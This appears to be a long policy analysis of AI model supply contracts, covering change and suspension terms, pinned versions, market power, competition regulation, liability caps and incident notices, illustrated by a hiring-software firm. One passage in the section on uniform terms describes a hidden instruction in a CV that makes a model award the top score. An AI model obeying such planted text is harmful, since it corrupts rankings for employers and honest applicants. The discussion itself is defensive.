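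### Changing the contract

Anthropic can change its commercial terms at any time. The new terms apply 30 days after it posts them or otherwise notifies the customer, or immediately if it made them because of a change in the law. They don't apply retroactively. The usage policy is part of the contract, so a new rule on automated hiring decisions could force the hiring-software firm to redesign its product.

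OpenAI's May 2025 agreement promised at least 30 days' notice only if OpenAI decided, "in its sole judgment", that a change materially affected the customer. Other changes applied as soon as OpenAI posted them, and customers accepted them by continuing to use the service. If OpenAI withdrew the right to request its yearly security report, and the hiring-software firm had promised employers that it would check that report every year, the firm could be unable to keep its promise long before the employers' subscriptions ended.

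Changes did not apply to an order form that both sides had already signed, unless the law required the change or the customer started using a newer service. Orders placed through an automated web page were not exempt. This exemption favours large buyers, who are more likely to negotiate and sign an order form.

OpenAI also agreed not to weaken the intellectual property indemnities in its service terms without the customer's written consent. It could protect a safety obligation or an audit right in the same way, if it agreed to one.

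The customer's main defence against a change is to leave. Anthropic's customers can end the contract at any time. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer had five business days to give notice after learning that an update had materially reduced functionality. The hiring-software firm could repeat its own tests in that time, since Facchini's October test of Claude, with 5,400 requests, took little more than an hour. But the firm could hardly commission an independent audit of a replacement model and sign a contract with a new supplier in five days.

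### Suspending access

Anthropic may suspend a customer who breaks its rules, when the service is at risk, or when the law forbids it to serve the customer. It may also suspend a customer if another company cuts off something the service needs, or if serving the customer would materially increase Anthropic's costs. On a broad reading, the last ground could cover a customer whose regulators had made the customer expensive to serve. Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension, and accepts no liability for the consequences. It can also end the contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice.

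In May 2025, OpenAI had narrower grounds for suspending a customer. It could do so to comply with the law, to respond to a breach, or to stop use that created a security risk, a credible risk of harm or legal liability. It promised to try to limit a security-related suspension to what was necessary, but could act without warning if it had to.

A suspension in 2026 showed how quickly customers can lose access to a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The programmer Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a test message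 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm. The error message recommended Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

If the hiring software had run on Fable 5, the firm could have followed that advice and ranked applicants with a model it had not audited, or stopped ranking them until access returned on 1 July. The firm could have avoided this choice by auditing a second model in advance.

Fable 5 also came back with a stricter safety classifier, a system that screens requests, though Anthropic left the model's weights unchanged. 9to5Google reported that requests the classifier blocked would go to Opus 4.8, and that users would be told. If the same arrangement applied to the hiring software, a cybersecurity specialist's application might trigger the classifier, since Anthropic notes that most flagged requests concern cybersecurity or biology. Opus 4.8 would then score that applicant, while Fable 5 scored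 the rest.

### Why suppliers want these powers

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the company has to retire some models because the cost and complexity of serving them are roughly proportional to their number. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* for a group of older models cites reliability and a simpler choice for customers.

Suppliers also need to act quickly when a model proves dangerous. If criminals found a way to make a model write working cyberattacks, a six-month notice period would leave it available to them for six months. An absolute right to an unchanged model would therefore make some safety problems worse. It could also require a supplier to defy a government order, which Anthropic could hardly have done to keep Fable 5 running for foreign customers.

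Security can justify an immediate change, but cost can't justify retiring a model in 60 days rather than six months, unless the supplier is very short of computing capacity. Neither is a reason to keep a change secret once the supplier has made it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially limited the model's usefulness for AI research without telling users, then reversed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A provider could make an urgent change and tell customers the same day, which would at least let them repeat their tests.

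### Pinned versions and self-hosting

A pinned version is a model that the provider promises not to replace under the same name. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. A pinned version protects the hiring-software firm from a redirect like Google's, and from being switched unexpectedly to a new model because it had asked for "the latest". The firm should use pinned versions wherever it can.

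The promise doesn't cover everything that affects a model's answers. Anthropic excludes the systems that route requests, the safety classifiers and the logic that selects each word, and it warns that changes to them can occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Anthropic had earlier written that developers could rely on "stable performance across different environments". In documentation that Facchini reviewed, OpenAI also acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

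Part of this exception is reasonable, since Anthropic used it to strengthen Fable 5's safeguards without replacing the model. A buyer would do better to ask for notice of such changes than for a ban on them. Facchini recommends that providers identify the version used in every response, and that customers record it, keep their exact test prompts and test again whenever a change is announced. But a version label may not reflect a change in the surrounding systems, so the firm would also need to test at regular intervals.

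A pinned version also ends when the provider retires it. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date, but customers have to ask its sales team. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and hopes to make old models available again. Access to a retired model could matter if a rejected applicant sued in 2028 over a ranking made in 2026 and the parties needed to rerun the test. The firm has no contractual right to that access, so it should keep its own records of inputs and outputs, as far as privacy law allows.

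Self-hosting an open-weight model gives the firm much more control. DeepSeek published the weights of V3.1, so a company running its own copy could have continued using it after Together AI withdrew it. Renting an open model from a host doesn't give the same protection, as Facchini's experience with Together AI shows. A firm that self-hosts still has to keep the software and settings that run the model unchanged, or it can cause version drift itself.

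Even then, an unchanged model keeps whatever bias it had when it was audited. If someone discovers a new way for applicants to manipulate its scores, no provider will quickly add a filter to block it.

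## Why suppliers refuse safety terms: market power, hidden quality and harm to others

A few companies sell most of the cloud capacity and models that businesses rent, and they promise little in their contracts about how a model will behave. Market power is one possible explanation. Kessler argued in 1943 that companies that dominate their markets use standard contracts to limit what they owe their customers. Some American courts have followed him, and consider whether the seller was a monopolist or had a large market share when they decide whether a contract term is too unfair to enforce.

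The right policy depends on why contracts lack audits and incident notices. If the cause is market concentration, competition authorities could get these terms included by making it easier to switch suppliers, but easier switching would do little if the cause lies elsewhere.

### Why even a monopolist might offer a good clause

Kessler's critics reply that a monopolist has no reason to refuse a clause that buyers would pay for. Suppose one company sells the only usable model and charges 100 a year, the most each customer would pay. An incident notice would cost the company 2 per customer and be worth 5 to each customer. With the notice in the contract, the company could charge 105 and earn 3 more per customer.

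If many suppliers competed, the contract would still include the notice, but competition would hold the price increase to about 2, so each customer would keep the gain of 3. Market power therefore affects who gets the 3, not whether the contract includes the notice. *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2008) sets out this reply using the example of warranties, which even a monopolist will offer if buyers would pay a premium for them.

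The reply depends on three assumptions that don't hold well for AI: buyers know what a clause is worth, they all value it about equally, and the contract affects only the buyer and the supplier.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Now suppose the hiring-software firm asks for an audit right instead. The audit would cost the model provider 8 and be worth 5 to the firm, because employers would complain less. It would also spare rejected applicants 20 of harm, because the auditor would catch biased rankings early. The total benefit would be 25, for a cost of 8.

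The contract will still leave out the audit right, even if providers compete more. A monopolist could raise its price by only 5 in return for the right, so it would lose 3. In a competitive market, a provider that offered the right would have to charge 8 more, and the firm would rather do without it. The applicants would gladly pay the remaining 3, but they don't know which model ranks them and have no practical way to pool their money.

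Legal liability could make the firm want the audit. If it expected to pay applicants for all the harm, the audit would be worth 25 to it. It would still want the audit if it expected to pay for more than 3 of the 20 in harm, or 15%. The real share may be lower than that, because applicants rarely learn why they were rejected and a small firm may go bankrupt before it can pay.

The figures are made up, and different ones could remove the problem. If an audit were worth 9 to the buyer, for example, it would be justified without counting outsiders' interests. The example assumes a separate audit for each customer. One independent audit, with a report shared among all customers, might cost the provider 8 in total and be worth 5 to each customer, so it would pay for itself once two customers wanted it. Providers already share security reports this way. Cost is therefore a good reason to refuse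 individual audits, but a weak reason to have no shared audit of how the model behaves. A shared audit would be worth less to the hiring-software firm if the auditor didn't test the model on job applications.

### Clauses that buyers don't read and promises they can't check

A clause brings in no extra revenue if buyers don't know it is there. The lawyer Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that the market can still produce good terms if enough buyers compare contracts. Suppliers then compete for these careful buyers, and because they can't tell which buyers are careful, they offer the good terms to everybody.

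How many careful buyers this takes depends on the supplier's profit per customer. Suppose a provider earns 10 from each of 100 customers, for a total of 1,000. Adding the incident notice without raising its price would cost 2 per customer and reduce the total to 800. Leaving the notice out would cost the provider 10 for every careful customer who moved to a rival that offered it. The provider would therefore include the notice only if more than 20 careful customers would otherwise leave.

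Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The licences were easy to find, so the effort of reading and understanding them probably put shoppers off.

Businesses that rent AI models surely read more of their contracts than retail shoppers do, at least when they have lawyers, but their care may not help other buyers. Bakos and colleagues explain that, in the theory, careless buyers benefit from careful ones only if sellers can't treat the two groups differently. Model providers often can. For example, when a bank returns a contract with its lawyers' comments, the provider learns that the bank reads contracts, and can give it a better deal while leaving the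 published terms unchanged.

A customer who reads the contract carefully still learns only what the provider promised, not what it did. Two providers might both promise to test for bias, with one spending millions on the tests and the other almost nothing. If the hiring-software firm can't tell them apart, it won't pay more for the careful provider, which then has less reason to be careful. An audit would reveal the difference, so a provider that tests thoroughly should want to offer one. If no provider offers an audit, their testing may be weaker than customers assume, though cost or secrecy could also be the reason.

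Suppliers may not know what a promise would cost them either. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler explain that offering a warranty exposes a seller to claims but lets it learn the warranty's real cost, which a seller that saves money in the short run by disclaiming the warranty never learns. A model provider that has never covered customers against discrimination claims has little idea how many it would face. It may also fear that the offer would attract the customers most likely to be sued. Every provider could therefore go on refusing for years, even if the promise would cost little.

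### Customers who want different things

A supplier with market power can keep a useful clause out of a contract when customers value it very differently. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist selling one product to everyone chooses its quality to suit the marginal buyer, the one who would stop buying if the price rose slightly. Other customers may care much more about quality, but they would keep buying anyway.

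A hypothetical provider offers the same contract to all ten of its customers. Nine are small firms that would each pay 100 for the model and 2 more for an audit right. The tenth is a bank that would pay 150 for the model and 90 more for the audit right. The right costs the provider 8 per customer.

| | Price that keeps all ten customers | Revenue | Cost of the audit right | Left for the provider |
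|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the audit right | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| With the audit right | 102 | 1,020 | 80 | 940 |

The provider leaves out the audit right, although it is worth 108 to the ten customers together and costs only 80. In a competitive market, a rival could win the bank by offering an audit, so Kessler has a point here. But a monopolist may instead offer stronger audit rights than the average customer wants, if the customers closest to leaving care most about audits.

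However, the provider can easily earn more by selling the audit right to the bank separately, charging up to 90 for something that costs it 8. We should therefore expect large customers with special needs to negotiate their own terms, while small ones get the standard contract. The small firms in this example lose little, since each values the audit right at only 2. But if an audit would have protected their job applicants, the applicants still lose that protection.

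### Software licences in more and less competitive markets

Marotta-Wurgler tested Kessler's claim on 647 software licence agreements from many segments of the industry. She had recorded their clauses on matters such as warranties, liability and support in *What's in a Standard Form Contract?* (2007). To judge how one-sided each licence was, she compared its terms with the default rules of US sales law, which apply when a contract doesn't address the point. She then examined whether the licences were harsher in concentrated markets, or when the seller had a large market share.

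Marotta-Wurgler found similar licence terms in concentrated and unconcentrated market segments, and from sellers with large and small market shares. The working-paper version of *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts* also reports that prices responded strongly to competition while licence terms did not.

This is good evidence against the idea that monopolists write unusually harsh contracts, but much weaker evidence that the contracts are good for buyers. Sellers may have offered similar terms because those terms suited most customers, or because customers compared prices and ignored the licence, so competition could lower prices but not improve the terms. Few shoppers open a licence, so I find the second explanation more convincing for ordinary software. It also fits Kessler's other worry, that buyers can't shop around when all competitors use the same clauses.

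Terms don't seem to have improved by themselves either. Public Citizen's *Marotta-Wurgler & Taylor on Changes in Consumer Standard Form Contracts* describes a follow-up study that compared 264 consumer software licences in 2003 and 2010. By 2010, 39% had materially changed at least one term, and the average licence had become more favourable to the seller.

The finding probably applies in part to AI, since small firms accept a model provider's terms online much as shoppers accepted software licences. The TermScout averages are also consistent with it, because the largest AI suppliers' terms were no harsher than the average vendor's and were more generous on some points.

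But someone who bought a copy of a program in 2003 could usually keep using it, whatever the seller did next. A customer who rents a model depends on the supplier every day, and the supplier can change the terms after the customer has built a product on the model. Market power could therefore matter more for model contracts than it did for the software licences.

The other difference is that Marotta-Wurgler could compare warranties because some sellers offered better ones than others. If no model provider offers an incident notice for faults in a model's behaviour, comparing concentrated and competitive markets can't explain why, because the clause is missing from both.

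### Who gets the contract changed

Customers sometimes get better terms than the published ones. For *Negotiating Cloud Contracts*, Hon, Millard and Walden (2012) interviewed cloud providers, customers and others in the market about changes customers had requested. The most negotiated subjects were liability, service levels, data protection and security, termination, the provider's right to change the service, and intellectual property. AI suppliers' terms today are weakest for customers on largely the same subjects.

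Customers won changes in large deals, and Hon and colleagues expected those changes to filter down into the standard terms. They also expected changes to filter up from regulators' action to protect consumers. If changes from large deals do reach the standard terms, the work of a bank's lawyers eventually helps the hiring-software firm, even though the provider can tell the two customers apart. The AI suppliers' intellectual property indemnities may be an example, although copyright lawsuits or competition could equally explain them.

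According to LexBlog (2014), most large cloud providers wanted to win larger institutional clients, and their next big target was banks and other regulated firms. Some providers were prepared to offer managed services that resembled traditional outsourcing. They had a commercial reason to be flexible because regulated customers were reluctant to share computing systems with others.

Smaller customers had less success negotiating terms. According to Business Law Today's *SaaS Agreements* (2021), many cloud providers still required customers to use a non-negotiable template, and most would adapt their software only for very large customers. Providers can improve their templates over time, but a small customer has to wait for those changes and can't negotiate a specific clause it needs.

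Bargaining power surely explains some of this pattern, but negotiation also has a fixed cost. A company with 50 employees spends about $9,800 a year on AI at the median rate in Kharazian's payment data. A few days of lawyers' time could use up the supplier's profit on that contract. Even a small provider that needs customers might refuse to negotiate with a firm of that size, while a contract worth millions easily justifies the legal fees.

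#### AI deals in 2026

Lawyers at Morgan Lewis, a firm that advises both buyers and sellers of AI, wrote in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (April 2026) that sophisticated buyers were pushing for performance-based warranties, audit rights and liability tied to outcomes, and that vendors were resisting some of these terms. They wrote that the balance was slowly shifting towards buyers, at least when the AI performed critical tasks for the customer. More deals included accuracy thresholds and a duty to put things right when the outputs fell short.

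Some buyers therefore want these terms enough to argue for them, which is the first condition for a chokepoint, and some sellers agree to them. However, Morgan Lewis gives no numbers, and the vendors it describes may mostly be software companies that rent their models. An employer might get an accuracy threshold from a hiring-software firm that has no matching promise from its model provider.

The terms that are becoming more common also protect the buyer's own business. An accuracy threshold, for example, is valuable to a company that relies on AI to process invoices. The audit example suggests that buyers will push much less hard for a clause that mainly protects rejected applicants. The Morgan Lewis lawyers don't mention buyers asking to be told about faults that affect other people.

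### The suppliers' case for uniform terms

Cloud providers say their contract templates are industry standard and result from low margins and shared services, according to Business Law Today. The shared-services argument is strong for some clauses. SCL's *‘Wandering Clouds’ Emerging Trends in Cloud Services Contracts* explains that when many clients use one platform, the supplier can't sensibly ask all of them to consent before it changes the system. If one bank could veto an update to a model, the provider would have to withhold the update from everyone or run an old version just for the bank.

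Other clauses cost a provider less per customer when many customers share the same service. A provider that tests a new model for bias against women does the work once, whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. Sending a notice to every customer also costs little more than sending it to one bank.

Security is a more serious objection to notices than cost. If a provider discovers that a hidden instruction in a CV can make the model give the top score, a detailed warning to thousands of customers will soon reach dishonest applicants too. The provider could delay the warning until it has fixed the fault, or it could tell customers to have a person check the rankings but leave out how the trick works. Security is therefore a good reason to limit what a notice contains, and sometimes to delay it, but not to withhold it permanently.

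An auditor might also expose a provider's secrets, such as its training data and methods. Some of this secrecy protects valuable research, but some may hide embarrassing test results. An independent auditor bound by confidentiality could report on the model's behaviour without revealing how the provider trained it.

These reasons would also apply to a small provider in a crowded market. But market power may let a supplier give a poor reason without losing the customer.

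### What competition remedies could achieve

Competition authorities can make it cheaper for customers to switch suppliers, which helps if another supplier offers a better contract. The incident notice costs a supplier 2 to provide and is worth 5 to the customer, so a rival could include it, charge 2 more than the current supplier, and leave the customer 3 better off before moving costs. If moving costs 10, the customer stays and the current supplier can safely refuse the notice, but if moving costs 1, the customer leaves. No customer would switch to get the audit right, even if moving were free, because it is worth less to the customer than it costs to provide.

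#### The United Kingdom

The UK has so far relied on voluntary steps by the cloud companies. An inquiry by its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services. It found that the two main obstacles to using another cloud were egress fees, which customers pay to move their data out, and technical differences that make it hard to combine services from different providers. It also criticised Microsoft for making its business software more expensive to run on rival clouds.

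The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board consider investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft had strategic market status, which would allow the CMA to impose binding rules on them. On 31 March, the board set out a different plan in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft would remove egress fees for UK customers who switch, for at least 180 days. A Google switching programme described in the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* had allowed 60 days. Amazon and Microsoft also agreed to lower the fees for customers who use several clouds at once, and to introduce products that connect their data centres directly.

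The decision surprised lawyers. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) predicted more debate about whether the CMA was underusing its new powers. Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services* (2026) noted that the companies' steps are non-binding. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, told The Stack that such commitments are difficult to enforce. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". The voluntary steps brought changes sooner than a long investigation would have, but customers have little protection if the companies withdraw them.

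The CMA concluded in October that the two companies could do more to improve choice, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). On 19 November it began asking developers how they control access to cloud services and how they use Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would also give Microsoft strategic market status for its business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027.

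#### The European Union

On 8 December 2026 the EU brought Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and Microsoft's, Azure, under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", very large digital companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. They are the first cloud services to be designated under the Act. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, says that proprietary technical features make it difficult for businesses to switch, and that heavy investment in AI reinforces the two companies' position. The companies have six months to comply.

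Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, identifies two duties under the Digital Markets Act that matter for cloud customers. Gatekeepers may not restrict users from switching between software and services accessed through the platform, and they must let users transfer their data continuously and in real time. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

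But Kirkwood notes that the EU wrote few of the DMA's other duties with cloud services in mind. The Act's rule on fair conditions of access, for example, covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not cloud platforms. AWS could therefore meet its new duties without changing its liability cap or giving anyone an audit right. A third investigation, into whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in the cloud market, is still open. The Commission opened it in November 2025 and aimed to finish within 18 months, by around May 2027.

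The EU's Data Act already gives customers a more general right to leave. Its switching rules, which have applied since September 2025, cover cloud providers of every size, not just gatekeepers. Under the Act as adopted in 2023, a provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible. It can charge no more than its own costs for the switch, and nothing from 12 January 2027.

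These rules would help a company with enormous amounts of data on AWS. The hiring-software firm's data is mostly job applications, which are small files, so egress fees are unlikely to keep it with its supplier. Moving from Claude to one of OpenAI's models would mean rewriting its instructions, repeating its tests and paying for a new bias audit. AI coding tools may reduce the engineering work, as the CMA expects them to for cloud customers, but the firm would still need the audit. The DMA decisions also don't cover Anthropic or OpenAI when they sell their models directly.

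## How liability and incident notices weaken along a chain of contracts

The hiring-software firm would benefit from a better contract with its model provider, but the employers that use the software couldn't enforce that contract. Every contract in the chain between an employer and the model provider affects what the employer can recover after a failure and how soon it hears of one.

### Why a contract doesn't bind the next supplier

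Privity of contract is the rule that only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe duties under it. Suppose the software firm promises an employer an audit of the underlying model. The model provider has promised the employer nothing, so it can turn the auditor away. If the audit never happens, the employer can sue the firm.

Two parties can agree to give an outsider rights under their contract. AWS excludes this in its Customer Agreement, apart from the indemnities, so an employer whose data passes through AWS has no claim under that agreement. But Microsoft's model-specific terms for Foundry, its platform for AI models, let xAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs enforce certain conditions directly against Microsoft's customers. For example, a company that uses Meta's Llama through Foundry must cover Meta against any outsider's claim related to that use. None of the three model makers promises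 anything in those terms about how its model will behave.

Under other kinds of law, a supplier can be liable to someone it has no contract with. A rejected job applicant might sue the model provider for discrimination or negligence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, to the makers of defective components and software. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would rarely help someone who was turned down for a job.

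#### Flow-down and back-to-back clauses

The employer could use a flow-down clause to oblige the software firm to impose the employer's requirements on its own suppliers. The clause doesn't bind the model provider unless the provider also signs an agreement to meet those requirements. If the provider refuses, the firm must either turn down the employer or accept a duty it can't fulfil.

In back-to-back contracts, the company in the middle obtains from its supplier the same promises, deadlines and liability limits that it gives its customer. If the model provider broke its promise, the software firm could pass the employer's whole claim on to the provider and lose nothing. This requires bargaining power in every contract in the chain. Black Forest Labs can make its customers bind their own users to terms that protect it equally well, and cut off users who break them, but the software firm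 has no such power over a model provider.

National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises buyers to require that vendors bind their suppliers to the same duties and take responsibility for those suppliers' failures. The software firm could accept that responsibility without asking the model provider, but it would have to pay for faults it didn't cause.

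Promises that match when the contracts are signed can also stop matching later. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to designate a model as "covered" and then keep and review customers' inputs and outputs for safety, even if it had agreed not to retain them. If the software firm had promised employers that no supplier would keep job applications, Anthropic's decision could put the firm in breach. The reviews may well catch dangerous misuse, but the firm would have to renegotiate with every employer.

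Shared template clauses could make bargaining easier. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act encourages the European Commission's AI Office to recommend voluntary terms for contracts between suppliers and the builders of high-risk systems. The paper also argues that model providers should state whether, and under what conditions, their models suit such systems. A clear statement about recruitment would help the software firm choose a model, but a provider can decline the voluntary terms.

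### A $1.5 million claim and a $40,000 cap

Suppose the software firm pays $40,000 a year for model access. An update makes the model score women lower, and a large employer has to compensate applicants and repeat a hiring round. The firm owes the employer $1.5 million under their contract. Its contract with the model provider caps liability at twelve months' fees, so the firm can recover at most $40,000 from the provider and has to cover the remaining $1.46 million itself.

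The firm may not get even the $40,000. It first has to show that the provider broke the contract, which is difficult when the provider supplies the model "as is". The provider could also argue that the debt to the employer is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. If the firm had been a customer for only three months, the cap would be about $10,000, the amount it had paid. The cap also covers all claims together. If ten employers each had a claim for $1.5 million, the firm would owe $15 million and could recover no more than $40,000.

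A higher cap would help only a little. National Law Review suggests "supercaps", which multiply the ordinary cap for serious kinds of harm. A cap of five times the yearly fees would let the firm recover at most $200,000, leaving it $1.3 million short.

The firm could protect itself with a cap in its own contract with the employer. If the cap equaled the $60,000 a year the employer paid for the software, the firm would owe $60,000 and recover up to $40,000. The employer would then bear $1.44 million of the loss. Each cap depends on the price paid under that contract, which may have little to do with the size of the harm.

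The provider has a reasonable case for limiting its liability. It earns $40,000 from this customer and may not know that the customer ranks job applicants. If such a failure had a 1% chance of happening each year, full liability would cost the provider $15,000 a year on average, and it would have to raise the price by more than a third to cover that. The software firm knows the stakes better and can decide what to promise employers.

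But the provider controls the update, and the cap weakens its financial reason to test the update. Suppose a hundred customers would each suffer the same $1.5 million loss. Their combined losses would be $150 million, but the provider would owe them at most $4 million in total. A $5 million test that was sure to prevent the failure would cost the provider more than it saved in liability. The provider might still run the test to protect its reputation, especially if customers were likely to find out about the fault.

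### Three deadlines of 72 hours

Suppose an attacker tampers with the model so that it favours certain applicants. The model provider must tell the hyperscaler, the hyperscaler must tell the software firm, and the software firm must tell the employer. Each has 72 hours to give notice after it learns of the attack.

If the provider discovers the attack on a Monday morning, the hyperscaler may hear about it on Thursday, the software firm on Sunday and the employer the following Wednesday, nine days after the discovery, even though every company met its deadline. If the software ranks 200 applicants a day, it has ranked 1,800 in that time.

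The delay grows if the 72 hours start only when a company has confirmed the incident. If each of the three companies first investigated for two days, the employer would hear after 15 days. Deadlines of 24 hours from discovery would reduce the total to three days.

If the employer instead demanded notice within 72 hours of the provider's discovery, the software firm could break its contract before it knew that anything had happened. It would be better for the provider to warn everyone at once. The provider doesn't know who the employers are, but it could publish the warning or let the software firm register the employers' email addresses. The employer would then hear within three days, even if no other deadline changed. Legal reporting deadlines may get the news to a regulator sooner, but the regulator won't necessarily tell employers.

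The rules on what counts as notice can cause further trouble. AWS treats an email to a customer as received when AWS sends it, whether or not the customer gets it. An email to a former employee's address might therefore count as notice to the software firm. Customers must send formal notices to AWS by fax, personal delivery, courier, or registered or certified mail. A registered letter takes effect three business days after posting. A support request would surely be faster, but it might not count as formal notice.

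A notice duty can also disappear from a supplier's terms. The terms for Claude on Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024) required each party to promptly report suspected breaches of the other's confidential information. Anthropic's August 2025 terms for Bedrock do not include this duty in their confidentiality section, although its separate data-processing agreement may require notice about personal data.

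### A fault that nobody has to report

An attack triggers the notice clauses, but other faults may not. Suppose an update makes the model give lower scores to applicants with career gaps, and the provider's contract doesn't require it to report this kind of fault. The provider finds and corrects the fault six weeks later. The software firm had promised to tell employers about any fault within 72 hours of learning of it, but it never learns of this one. Every company has kept its promises, yet the applicants rejected during those six weeks never find out about the fault.

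The provider may have kept quiet for commercial reasons, but sometimes no company knows about a fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk, and that some risks come from how several companies' technologies interact. For example, the model might slightly favour a confident writing style, while the software firm instructs it to reward leadership. Together, these might lower the ranking of women who describe their work modestly, even though each company's tests found nothing wrong.

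Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along its chain. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps who is one step further away. The model provider does not know how each customer uses its model, and the software firm does not know how the model was trained. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often no company knows enough to assess the risks properly. If an employer notices strange rankings, it may be unable to tell which supplier caused them.

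The paper also argues that the chain's structure suits the largest suppliers. A provider with many customers depends little on any one of them, while each customer may depend on the provider for its whole product. The provider can therefore keep control of the model while disclaiming responsibility for the results in its contracts. This account of how information and responsibility get lost is convincing, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often that happens.

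*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and Klyman, 2025) argues that AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare capacity that help other industries find, isolate and correct faults. A carmaker can trace a bad batch of airbags to particular cars and recall them, but an employer that doesn't know which model ranked its applicants can't identify and correct the scores affected by a faulty model.

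Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, have begun to document which organisations depend on which. They started with 36 model providers, searched the web month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting map contains about 9,700 organisations. It could help a regulator find companies that a faulty model might affect, but coverage is best around the large providers and private deals are missing, so a small hiring-software firm may not appear.

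### What changes when a hyperscaler sells the model

Buying a model through a hyperscaler can make it harder to tell who is responsible for a fault. When the software firm uses Claude on Bedrock, it pays AWS, which runs the model. Anthropic states in its terms that it isn't responsible for the cloud platform, and AWS gives no warranty for other companies' models. If the rankings suddenly changed, the firm would have to work out whether Anthropic's model or the way AWS ran it was the cause before deciding which company to pursue.

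The division of responsibility is clearer on Microsoft's platform. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service even when it runs on Microsoft's infrastructure. Microsoft bills customers, who also accept its marketplace terms. Responses carry identifiers that help support teams at both companies trace a request. Microsoft classes models sold by other companies as "Non-Microsoft Products", so a complaint about Claude's rankings would go to Anthropic.

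AWS itself sells Mistral's and Alibaba's models, and its terms limit Mistral's liability to much less than twelve months' fees. The table shows how much the software firm could recover from the model maker if the firm spent its $40,000 evenly over the year.

| Model | Cap on the model maker's liability | Most the firm could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Fees for the previous 12 months | $40,000 |
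| Anthropic service in beta (pre-release) | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower | $1,000 |
| Mistral model on Bedrock | €10,000 or 4 months' payments, whichever is lower | €10,000, unless a euro costs more than $1.33 |
| Mistral open-source model on Bedrock | €1,000 or 1 month's payments, whichever is lower | €1,000 |

Black Forest Labs' terms on Foundry go further, requiring customers to give up all claims against the company over its models' outputs or a failure to filter content adequately, including claims they don't yet know they have. A customer could therefore discover a serious safety fault in a model and have no contractual claim against the company that made it.

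A hyperscaler's promises may also depend on its suppliers. AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important function, but it can end the whole agreement immediately if it loses a partner whose technology it uses to provide its services.

A hyperscaler buys or resells far more than the software firm does, so in principle it could demand notices of model faults and pass them on to all its customers. The published terms don't promise customers these notices, and they don't show whether hyperscalers have obtained them for themselves.

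### What firms can do without the supplier's agreement

#### Insurance

The software firm could insure itself against the $1.46 million gap. National Law Review advises buyers to require vendors to carry errors and omissions insurance, which covers losses from faulty professional services, along with cyber and media liability cover. The firm would need to check that its policy covers discrimination caused by an AI model, because many policies were written for other risks.

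If the chance of a $1.5 million claim is 1% a year, the insurer would need to charge about $15,000 a year before its own costs and profit. It might charge less if the firm tested its software regularly, which would give the firm a financial reason to test. But if many of the insurer's customers used the same model, one bad update could lead them all to claim at once. The insurer might then charge more or refuse to cover the risk.

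#### Testing

Daily tests with paired applications could find a fault long before a notice arrived. If the firm used 1,000 pairs that differed only in gender, and chance differences within each pair had a standard deviation of 5 points, the test would detect an average gender difference of half a point almost nine times out of ten. It would miss a bias against career gaps unless the firm also included pairs that differed in that way.

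Some contracts restrict testing. Cohere's terms on Bedrock forbid customers from using its models for benchmarking, yet make them responsible for checking that outputs are accurate and suitable. The firm could argue that a bias test is part of that check, but getting written permission would be safer. Mistral's terms on Foundry ban vulnerability testing, so adversarial tests would be risky under them, as they are under OpenAI's.

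#### Several suppliers

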